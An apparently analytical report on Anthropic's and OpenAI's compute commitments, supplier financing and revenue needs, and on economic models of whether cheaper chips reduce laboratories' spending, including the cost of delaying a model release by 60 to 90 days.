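| 542–567 | Forlini | 417 in contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus 125–150 for TPU capacity in 2028–2031 |
| Up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| About 800 | Mowshowitz | A round total from the October prospectus |
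| 895.4 | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment |

The lowest total is the sum of $110.0 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google (the figure before the amendment), $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. It combines three amounts that Anthropic must pay with one that it can largely avoid by giving notice. Adding $86 billion for the Nscale and Lambda contracts gives about $475 billion. The $86 billion figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which breaks down the $750 billion total in an earlier draft of the prospectus. That total also included more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom and up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation.

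The $417 billion is probably the sum of many contracts, since it covers several suppliers and terms of one to 20 years, although Forlini described it as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. The extra $125–150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of payments for TPU capacity. The table of contractual commitments in the October prospectus excludes it because the amount depends on delivery and price.

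Rijo reported the most complete total, $895.4 billion, but it is not a fixed debt. About $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment no longer applies if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site. The remaining $681.6 billion is firmer, though some of it is not due for many years.

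The payments due soon matter more to the pressure on Anthropic today than the total does. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, about 8% of the $895.4 billion total. Only $4.3 billion of the year's payments comes from the conditional or terminable contracts. The company has about $264 billion available, almost four times the year's commitments.

### How fast Anthropic's revenue must grow

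Anthropic says it must expand revenue rapidly, but it also told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." The filed figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth it needs in the coming year.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due to suppliers. Its other costs, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, were about $4.6 billion in the quarter, or $18 billion a year. If those costs stayed flat and the payments due made up the whole compute bill, Anthropic would need about $88 billion in annual revenue to break even. That is 30% above the third quarter's pace, and revenue grew 47% in that quarter.

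Anthropic's bill for the year would be up to $17 billion higher if it kept its SpaceX capacity all year, which would raise its break-even revenue to about $105 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts $45.8 billion of the year's payments as longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion as conditional ones. That leaves about $20 billion, most of it probably for SpaceX. At $3.1 billion a month, $20 billion would cover only six or seven months, so the total seems to be based on Anthropic leaving SpaceX as soon as it can.

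Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue over the same four quarters on two paths. Revenue comes to $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's rate. On the slower path Anthropic falls $6 billion short, or about $24 billion if it keeps SpaceX, and its cash easily covers either amount. On the faster path it has a surplus of roughly $90 billion or more. Anthropic therefore does need growth, but not urgently in 2027 unless sales stall or fall.

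Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly because about 80% of it in the first half, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use. As of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers by September 2027. Rijo reported that by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Those customers can also reduce their spending quickly.

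If Anthropic's sales had been 15% lower in the third quarter and its costs unchanged, its adjusted profit would have disappeared. Price competition could cause part of such a drop even if customers stay. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively, and business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue.

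Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who violated its usage policy. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A company with large fixed costs has a financial reason to delay removing such customers.

### What a delay of 60 to 90 days costs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same period is useful for estimating what holding back a release would cost.

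Anthropic's compute bill for 60 to 90 days would be $3.7 billion to $5.5 billion at the second quarter's rate of $5.6 billion, and $6.4 billion to $9.6 billion at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI, at $45 billion a year, would burn $7.4 billion to $11.1 billion in cash over the same period. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's is net of revenue and Anthropic's is not. Both companies would spend most of this money whether or not they released a model, so these figures don't measure the cost of the delay.

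Existing products would also keep bringing in revenue during the wait. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in $11.1 billion to $16.6 billion, more than its compute bill. After all other costs, its operating loss would be only about $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion. OpenAI's cash burn figure already includes continuing revenue, so it doesn't need this adjustment.

A laboratory that delays a launch loses the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during the delay. Between the second and third quarters, quarterly sales grew by $5.4 billion at Anthropic and $3.3 billion at OpenAI. If a launch immediately raised quarterly sales by the same amounts, a delay of 60 to 90 days would cost Anthropic $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion in sales and OpenAI $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion.

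Serving those sales would have taken compute that the laboratory can use for research or safety tests in the meantime. The cost of serving customers was about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 57% of OpenAI's in 2025. At those rates, the freed compute would be worth $0.5–0.8 billion to Anthropic and $1.2–1.9 billion to OpenAI if it replaced compute they would otherwise have bought, and nothing if it stood idle.

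| Over 60 to 90 days | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or cash burn with no new model | 0.4–0.6 | 7.4–11.1 |
| Sales lost to the delay | 3.5–5.3 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Value of compute put to other use | 0.5–0.8 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Net cost of the delay | 3.0–4.5 | 0.9–1.4 |

The assumption about sales probably overstates the effect of one launch. Some of the growth came from older models and new customers, and a new model takes time to win business. But the estimate would be too low if customers moved to a rival and stayed. Losing 5% of its revenue for a year would cost Anthropic a further $3.4 billion. If all laboratories waited at the same time, as they would under a law, customers would have less reason to switch, and more of the sales would be postponed rather than lost.

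On these figures, Anthropic would lose more from a delay than OpenAI because it gains more sales each quarter and keeps more of each sale. Yet $4.5 billion is less than 2% of the money Anthropic has available. A delay would add only about 12% to the cash OpenAI burns in those weeks, or 29% if the freed compute stood idle.

OpenAI must raise the other $7.4 billion to $11.1 billion in any case. If investors took a late model as a sign of weakness and withheld funding, the damage could be many times greater than the lost sales. Its accounts therefore suggest that the pressure to release comes more from the need to secure the next funding round than from the direct cost of waiting.

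### What lower supplier margins would change

The next table applies the 14% to 28% fall in compute bills that might follow if Nvidia halved its prices to both laboratories. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is assumed to be half of the roughly $80 billion it will pay out, because about half of its costs went to Microsoft in 2025.

| | Anthropic, third quarter ($bn) | OpenAI, full year 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
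| Compute bill | 9.9 | About 40 |
| Saving | 1.4–2.8 | 5.6–11.2 |
| Operating result or cash flow before the saving | −0.6 | −45 |
| After the saving | +0.8 to +2.2 | −39 to −34 |

Anthropic would move from a small loss to a profit, though the figures overstate its saving because it also runs TPUs and Trainium chips. If the price fell only for the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, Anthropic would save $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion in the quarter, which would still cover its operating loss.

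OpenAI would still need at least $34 billion from investors. Even if every supplier gave up its whole gross margin, which is perhaps 72% of the bill, OpenAI would burn about $16 billion. Its 2025 accounts lead to the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. If Microsoft had charged nothing that year, OpenAI would still have made an operating loss of about $4 billion.

For either laboratory, a year of such savings would more than pay for one delay of 60 to 90 days. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would save $5.5 billion to $11.0 billion a year, while a delay would cost it at most $5.3 billion. Cheaper compute could therefore fund a useful delay if the laboratory kept the savings for that purpose.

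Anthropic's contracts set minimum payments in dollars, so cheaper chips could reduce its bill only where it planned to spend more than the minimum. If Google charged 20% less for an hour of compute, Anthropic would still owe at least $121.3 billion and would have to use 25% more hours to spend it. If the contract also fixed the hourly price, Anthropic would gain nothing from cheaper chips. Under a dollar minimum, a price cut gives a laboratory more compute, which helps it build its next model sooner but does little to reduce its need for revenue.

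The SpaceX agreements are the main exception among the large contracts. From early 2027, Anthropic can threaten to leave on 90 days' notice if rental prices fall. A 20% discount on $3.1 billion a month would save it about $1.9 billion a quarter. SpaceX can make the same threat if prices rise.

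## Who finances the compute

OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, and Anthropic will lease many of its future chips from companies that borrow to buy them. Some of the money is supplier financing, which is equity, loans or guarantees that a chip or cloud company gives to a customer who buys its compute. High margins help suppliers fund this, so the margins that raise a laboratory's compute bill can also help the laboratory pay it.

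Each source of money creates a different deadline.

| Source | What the provider gets | Deadline for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Part ownership | No repayment, but results must attract buyers before the next sale |
| Supplier equity | Part ownership, often alongside a large order | Later instalments may depend on sales or on installing chips |
| Convertible note | Repayment with interest, or shares | A repayment date, unless the holder takes shares |
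| Loan secured on chips | Interest, and the chips after a default | Repayment before the chips lose their value |
| Lease through a separate company | Rent | Regular payments for a fixed term, whether or not sales grow |
| Guarantee of resale value | A chip sale that lenders might otherwise refuse to fund | None of its own; it makes the loan or lease easier to get |

### A supplier's investment as a discount

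Suppose a laboratory buys $10 billion of chips and the supplier invests $3 billion in the laboratory. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost the supplier $2.5 billion to produce, so it gains $4.5 billion in cash after buying the shares. The laboratory spends a net $7 billion, as if it had received a 30% discount, but gives the supplier shares in exchange.

If the supplier had cut its price to $7 billion instead, it would have gained the same cash but no shares. Its gross margin would have fallen to 64%, and other customers would have asked for the same price. The laboratory's owners would have preferred the price cut. It would also have reduced the laboratory's annual expense for the chips, spread over five years, from $2 billion to $1.4 billion. The investment reduces the cash that the laboratory must find elsewhere, but not its operating loss.

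The comparison with a discount also assumes that the laboratory could not have sold the same shares to someone else for $3 billion. If a pension fund would have paid that much, the supplier's money made little difference.

A high margin makes it safer for a chip supplier to invest in a laboratory that buys its chips. Suppose the supplier invests $3 billion and sells the laboratory $10 billion of chips. At a 75% margin, the supplier would still be $4.5 billion ahead if its shares in the laboratory became worthless. At a 25% margin, the chips would cost $7.5 billion to supply, and the supplier would lose $0.5 billion.

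If a chip supplier invests $3 billion in a laboratory that buys $10 billion of its chips, the effect on the laboratory depends on what it would have bought without the investment. If it would have bought $10 billion of chips anyway, it now needs $3 billion less from other investors. If it would have bought only $7 billion, it gets 43% more chips for the same net cash, but needs more revenue to pay for the extra electricity and buildings.

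### Suppliers as shareholders

In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Under the same agreement, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, as Augment reported. Amazon's full investment would equal about a quarter of the promised spending, but four-fifths of it depends on those milestones. This condition is direct evidence that supplier financing can add to commercial pressure.

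Amazon's older investments put almost no pressure on Anthropic. Amazon lent it $8 billion through convertible notes, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. At that price, Amazon can convert each dollar it lent into shares worth about $40 or $16, depending on the conversion price, so it has no reason to ask for repayment unless the share price collapses.

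After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google owned 13.7%. Amazon's stake would reach 23.8% if it converted all its notes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion, of which roughly $260 billion was paper profit. Investors with gains that large can wait longer for returns.

Owning part of a laboratory gives a chip supplier only a weak reason to charge it less. If Amazon raises Anthropic's bill by $100, it gains $100 as a seller and loses about $15 as an owner. The shares Amazon received for its notes carry no votes while Amazon holds them, so its influence comes mainly from its contracts and its control of the chips.

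In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. A year later, seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the rest. Anthropic says they paid the same $83 a share as the public, so this sale looks less like a hidden discount than the example does.

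OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after its reorganization in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month earlier, Nvidia had proposed investing up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, which would have tied the money to larger purchases. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a smaller Nvidia investment of $30 billion, along with $50 billion from Amazon.

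### How much of Nvidia's margin returns to the industry

Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of shares in AI companies in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*), nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its sales over the three quarters to October 2026 were $293.6 billion, so it put about 20 cents of each dollar of sales back into the industry as equity.

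If Nvidia had charged half as much for the same equipment, its customers would have saved about $147 billion, 2.5 times what Nvidia invested. Nvidia would have had about $50 billion left after operating expenses and before tax, too little to make the same investments out of profit. Its customers as a group would still gain more from lower prices than they receive in investment.

High chip margins can relieve the pressure to commercialize on the few laboratories that Nvidia chooses to back, at the expense of everyone else who buys chips. Halving Nvidia's prices might have saved OpenAI $5.6 billion to $11.2 billion in 2026, much less than Nvidia's $30 billion investment in the company. The saving would recur each year and would not require OpenAI to give up shares, but the investment provides more money now. In a shortage, cloud companies might also keep the benefit of a price cut, whereas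 an equity investment goes directly to the laboratory.

### Leases and guarantees for Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's partner-run data centers depend on leased TPUs. A company set up only for this purpose borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom receives the price of the chips, including its profit, long before Anthropic finishes paying rent. Lenders wait longer to be repaid, and Broadcom protects many of them by guaranteeing part of the chips' resale value.

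Two financings of this kind were in place by late 2026.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Main financiers | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Broadcom's guarantee | Up to $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |

In the October deal, Broadcom's guarantee equals the senior debt, which the separate company must repay first, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the $63 billion total. Broadcom expects to start delivering the chips in 2027.

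A high margin would also help Broadcom absorb losses on the guarantee. Suppose the whole $63 billion had gone to Broadcom for equipment, Anthropic stopped paying, and the chips turned out to be worthless. Broadcom might then have to return 69% of the price. It would break even at a 69% gross margin, keep 6 cents of each dollar of sales at 75%, and lose 19 cents at 50%. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is unknown.

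The guarantees total about $72.5 billion, or 63% of the AI chip revenue that Broadcom expects in its 2027 fiscal year. Wall Street analysts thought the risk was limited and the potential gain was large, according to a Korean article by 김 (2026), *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다*. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time.

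Broadcom intends to make more such guarantees. It announced the June deal as the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI (Broadcom, 2026). The first $35 billion was for a little over one gigawatt. At a similar cost, 20 gigawatts would need up to $700 billion, far more than Broadcom could guarantee out of its present profits.

Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, or from a financing partner that Broadcom chooses, through notes that may convert into Anthropic shares. The loan could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct. Forlini also lists $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

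The loan would help Anthropic least in a crisis. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, the prospectus includes a warning that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Anthropic has already placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It also told investors that Broadcom being both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest".

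Leasing spreads the cost of the chips over several years but adds interest, including interest on the supplier's profit. At 8% a year, interest on $63 billion would be about $5 billion in the first year. If Broadcom's gross margin were 60%, about $3 billion of the interest Anthropic paid through its rent would be on gross profit that Broadcom had already earned.

Once all the capacity is running, the rent will average about $25 billion a year before interest. Anthropic's cash could cover that for years, but a laboratory with less cash would need continued sales revenue to pay it.

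### OpenAI's partners and their debt

Other companies have done much of the borrowing for OpenAI's data centers. Oracle announced in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year to build capacity for OpenAI and other customers, about half of it through debt. CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips and its customers' rental contracts. Both companies must pay their lenders on time even if OpenAI pays late, so they can't easily let OpenAI postpone its rent.

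OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing in its own name is expensive, according to Dina. A partner with a rating can borrow more cheaply and build the data center, and OpenAI repays it through rent. OpenAI avoids the upfront cost but has to accept long contracts, because the partner's lenders want to know that someone will use the building.

In October 2025, AMD effectively gave OpenAI a discount on its chips by granting it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. It can sell the shares to help pay for the chips, and it gives up no ownership in itself. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and had to offer more to win the order. Competition among suppliers may therefore improve a laboratory's financing before it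 lowers the list price of a chip. But OpenAI gets the full benefit only if it buys a very large number of chips, so the discount also encourages larger purchases.

### The dispute over circular deals

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's money goes to a laboratory and comes back as sales. Broadcom, for example, has offered to lend Anthropic $42 billion and expects Anthropic to become its largest compute customer in 2027. Some of a supplier's revenue growth may then come from its own lending, and other investors may mistake that growth for demand from people who use AI.

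The deals also concentrate losses. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies would lose value. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason. Broadcom could both lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

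Outsiders have trouble measuring the risk. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and data center hosts, and found 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not mention it in the prospectus. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

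Defenders of the deals argue that the chips are real and that customers pay to use them. Manufacturers in many industries lend to their customers, and such a loan is sound if the customer can repay it from sales to others. By this test, Anthropic's current spending is not circular, because its third-quarter revenue was well above its compute bill. Some of its revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which use its models, but this would change the conclusion only if their share were large. Suppliers also provided only 22% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

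The criticism fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI needs new investment to keep buying compute. Even so, Nvidia's equity investments probably paid for at most 20% of its revenue, the share of sales it returned to the industry, because the companies it funded also spent money on staff and other suppliers. Most of Nvidia's sales would remain without these investments. Anthropic's long-term commitments are harder to defend than its current spending, because they depend on future sales.

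### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's funding round

Investors treated the two laboratories very differently in late 2026. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. It began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that investors had first expected, and by early December its value had slipped to $1.4 trillion. The lower share price did not oblige the company to return any of the money it had raised.

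In September, OpenAI began seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, then gave investors more time. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). That would cover about three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. A financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

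OpenAI's valuation is higher relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation was about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while OpenAI's $1.25 trillion was about 31 times. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would have been worth about $830 billion. The gap would be smaller if both companies counted sales through cloud companies the same way. One investor in both told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be "within 20 per cent of one another".

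To justify a $1.25 trillion valuation at Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue, OpenAI would need about $60 billion of annual revenue, 50% more than its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew by about that percentage in the third quarter alone. OpenAI has postponed its public offering to the first half of 2027, so one or two more quarters of fast growth could greatly change its share price. This gives it a strong reason to release products before the offering.

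The serious danger for OpenAI is that investors refuse to buy shares at any price it will accept. It could manage a somewhat lower price. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI must sell 1.6% of the company. If a delayed model reduced the valuation by 10%, it would have to sell about 1.8%, which would cost existing owners about $2 billion more. A delay of 60 to 90 days might cost a similar amount in lost sales, between $2.2 billion and $3.2 billion.

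### What shareholders and lenders expect

Public shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but can't ask Anthropic for their money back, so the share sale gives Anthropic more time than a loan of the same size would. Shareholders exert pressure less directly, through the share price. When the price falls, employees whose pay includes shares lose money, and any shares Anthropic sells later would raise less money. A low price would also make Broadcom less likely to take shares in place of repayment, so the notes it holds would become more like ordinary debt.

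Listed companies report results every quarter, which makes a late launch easier for investors to see. If a model's launch moves from late March to early April, its first sales fall into the next quarter's report, even though the company has lost only a few days of revenue. Anthropic has not yet reported a quarter as a listed company, so there is no direct evidence of how its shareholders would react.

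Lenders receive the same interest whether a new model is a modest success or a great one, but they can lose their money if an accident or a ban stops sales. They may accept a delay that makes such a loss less likely, as long as the laboratory keeps making its payments. Shareholders gain more from a great success, so they may accept more risk to achieve it before competitors do.

This difference matters most when money is short. Anthropic can hold back a model and pay its rent and interest from cash. OpenAI has to persuade new investors first, and the partners that built its data centers must keep paying their own lenders in the meantime.

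## Economic theory on whether cheaper chips lower spending

Whether cheaper compute lowers a laboratory's bill depends on how much more the laboratory then buys. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

### Price elasticity

If the elasticity e is the same at every price, purchases are proportional to the price raised to the power −e, and the bill is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − e. A 20% price cut then has these effects:

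| Elasticity | Change in compute bought | Change in bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | None |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Some forecasts implicitly assume an elasticity of zero. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and that laboratories want 2.5 times as much computation each year. The cost of a computation falls by 25% a year in the base case and 10% a year in a shortage. By 2028 a run would cost about $5.3 billion in the base case and $7.6 billion in the shortage. Cheaper compute lowers spending here only because the amount of computation laboratories want does not depend on its price.

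A laboratory's price elasticity of demand for chips probably differs between uses. Customers determine how much inference it has to run, while its own researchers can nearly always find another experiment to run. If half of its chip spending had an elasticity of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, a 20% price cut would leave total spending almost unchanged.

### A contest for one prize

Rivalry is one reason to expect an elasticity of about 1. Suppose n equal laboratories compete for a prize worth V, net of all costs except compute. Each buys an amount x of compute at a price r per unit, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total compute bought. V can also be the profit from a market that the laboratories divide in proportion to their compute.

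When every laboratory holds x, one more unit raises its owner's chance of winning by (n−1)/(n²x). The laboratory keeps buying until the value of that extra chance equals the price:

V(n−1)/(n²x) = r

Multiplying both sides by x gives each laboratory's bill:

rx = (n−1)V/n²

The price of compute does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so it does not affect how much each laboratory spends. With three laboratories and a $900 billion prize, each spends $200 billion. At $1 billion per unit of compute, that buys each laboratory 200 units. At half the price, each still spends $200 billion but gets 400 units, and its chance of winning is still one in three.

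A laboratory that kept the saving would be worse off. If it stayed at 200 units while its two rivals went to 400, it would save $100 billion, but its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 20%, reducing its expected revenue by $120 billion.

Doubling a laboratory's compute may not double its strength in the contest. In Jensen and colleagues' model, performance rises with compute raised to a power, and the chance of winning depends on performance. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a general formula that covers this case. If performance rises with the square root of compute, each of the three laboratories spends $100 billion instead of $200 billion, whatever the price of compute.

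*Search Contests* (2026) reaches the same result with a different model. Each player pays for one random draw after another until it finds one good enough to accept, much as a laboratory might run experiments until one succeeds. With three players and a $900 billion prize, each spends $300 billion on average, whatever a draw costs. If the cost of a draw falls from $1 billion to $500 million, a player accepts about one draw in 600 instead of one in 300, so its average spending stays the same.

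In that model, the players' combined spending equals the value of the prize. Competition between laboratories may be less wasteful, because they release one model after another and an early success can discourage the others. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows that total spending stays below the value of the prize in such a series of battles. This affects the size of the laboratories' bills, but it does not show that cheaper compute would reduce them.

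### Patent races

The contest above leaves out time. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm makes one upfront investment and then waits for a discovery. A larger investment makes an early discovery more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the industry's research effort, times the chance that any firm has succeeded by then. That share is the firm's chance of winning in the contest above. The patent race that Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed in 1980 is also equivalent to that contest under certain conditions.

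When the model accounts for time, cheaper compute slightly raises spending. Suppose three laboratories race for a $900 billion prize, the interest rate is 10% a year, and research speed is proportional to compute. If compute is priced so that the first success takes a year on average, each laboratory spends about $190 billion. If that price halves, each spends about $195 billion and the average wait falls to just under six months. The prize is worth more when it arrives sooner, which gives the laboratories an added reason to buy compute.

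Loury also found that each firm invests less as more rivals join, although the first discovery comes sooner. This result depends on firms paying upfront. *Cash Breeds Success*, by Enrique Schroth and Dezsö Szalay, studies a race in which firms pay for most of their research as they go. When rivals do more research in that race, a firm does more too, until no investor will fund it. A long compute contract resembles Loury's upfront investment, while renting by the hour is closer to paying as you go.

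*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies patent-race theory to AI laboratories. Its model fixes the growth of compute in advance, and laboratories choose only what share of their compute to use for research. The model therefore cannot show how chip prices affect laboratories' spending, though it can show how rivalry affects their speed.

### A spending limit set by investors

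Laboratories may be unable to raise the $200 billion that each would like to spend in the contest. If investors will give each laboratory only $120 billion, each spends all of it. When the price of chips halves, each laboratory still spends $120 billion, because it would still like to spend $200 billion. It therefore buys twice as many chips, just as it would without the funding limit.

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, gives a reason why laboratories might always invest as much as they can borrow. If revenue rises exponentially with a model's skill, each improvement is worth more than the last. Kuhle points to Google, which planned $185 billion of AI investment for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025. Kuhle's economic model is mainly about people's spending on education and was fitted to household incomes, so applying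 it to AI is an analogy.

In a milder version of Kuhle's model, revenue rises with a fixed power of investment, and a company stops investing before it reaches its limit. If revenue rises with the square root of the compute the company buys, halving the price of compute doubles its spending. The company has no rivals in this model, so competition is not the only reason a laboratory might spend what it saves on cheaper compute. The lower price also makes more projects worth doing.

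The limit can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in larger models if that investment fails to bring in revenue. Cheaper chips could increase investment by making a laboratory look more attractive to investors.

Schroth and Szalay explain that a shortage of cash holds research back because a firm that needs more outside money must promise investors a larger share of the prize, so it gains less from winning and puts in less effort. In data on US drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, firms were more likely to win a patent race when they had more cash and less likely when their rivals did. By this logic, a laboratory that saves money on compute needs less outside funding and has a stronger reason to expand its research. The effect disappears once a firm has enough money of its own, so it would matter more for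 OpenAI than for Anthropic.

### Contracts signed at the old price

A price cut can raise a laboratory's spending if it has already agreed to buy some units at the old price. Suppose each of the three laboratories has contracted to buy 150 units at $1 billion each, and the market price then falls to $0.5 billion. Each laboratory still expands to 400 units, because its decision to buy one more depends on the new price. It pays $150 billion for the units under contract and $125 billion for the other 250, so its bill rises from $200 billion to $275 billion.

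A laboratory without old contracts could buy the same 400 units for $200 billion, so long contracts put established laboratories at a disadvantage when prices fall. The disadvantage grows if investors refuse to fund the extra $75 billion, because a laboratory with $50 billion left to spend could add only 100 units and would fall behind.

The result changes if the contract fixes a total payment and lets the price per unit follow the market. The laboratory then gets 300 units for its $150 billion and buys 100 more for $50 billion, so its bill stays at $200 billion. Anthropic's dollar minimums would work this way if the hourly prices in its contracts followed the market.

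### New entrants

Jensen and colleagues keep the number of laboratories fixed, but cheaper compute can bring in new ones. Suppose each laboratory has to buy $60 billion of compute per generation of models to reach the frontier, and then competes for the prize as before. Three laboratories would each earn $100 billion before this entry cost and $40 billion after it. If a fourth entered, each would earn $56 billion before the entry cost, which is too little to cover it, so the fourth stays out.

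If the price of compute halves, the entry cost falls to $30 billion. A fourth and a fifth laboratory then enter, because five can each earn $36 billion before the entry cost. A sixth would reduce each laboratory's earnings to $25 billion and make a loss.

Each laboratory's bill, including the entry cost, falls from $260 billion to $174 billion. Its expected revenue falls further, from $300 billion to $180 billion, because it shares the prize with more rivals. Its expected profit therefore falls from $40 billion to $6 billion. But the industry's total spending rises from $780 billion to $870 billion.

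Loury's model has the same tendency. When research is efficient only above a minimum scale, firms keep entering until they have competed away all the profit. The example exaggerates how easily this could happen to AI laboratories, since a new laboratory also needs researchers and customers, which cheaper chips do not provide.

### A smaller prize

Cheaper compute may also lower what customers pay. If laboratories cut their prices to win business and the prize shrinks from $900 billion to $600 billion, each of the three spends $133 billion. That is $67 billion less than before, but each laboratory's expected revenue falls by $100 billion. If lower prices attracted enough new customers to raise the prize to $1,200 billion, each laboratory would spend $267 billion and still be better off.

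*Memory Scarcity* advises laboratories with closed models to price their best models separately from the mass market, where prices are falling, and not to rely on the mass market for profit. A laboratory that managed this would protect much of its prize. It would also need to keep its best model ahead of its rivals', which is a reason to keep buying compute.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines who gains when compute costs fall. It assumes that one AI provider serves two competing firms, which build products on the provider's model as the legal companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's. The provider sets one price for adapting the model to a firm's data (fine-tuning) and another for running it. The firms then decide how much data to use and what to charge consumers.

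As compute gets cheaper, the provider lowers the price of fine-tuning. Both firms use more data to improve their products, and neither gains much advantage over the other. They spend more on preparing data, and the provider may charge them more to run the model. If compute was expensive to begin with, these costs outweigh the savings and the firms' profits fall. The provider's profits and the benefit to consumers always rise.

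A laboratory that sells to businesses is in the provider's position, so the model seems to predict that it would gain. But the provider in the model has no competitors, and the model leaves out the cost of training the original AI model and running it for customers. When laboratories buy compute, they are more like the two firms, since they compete on quality and can all improve at once.

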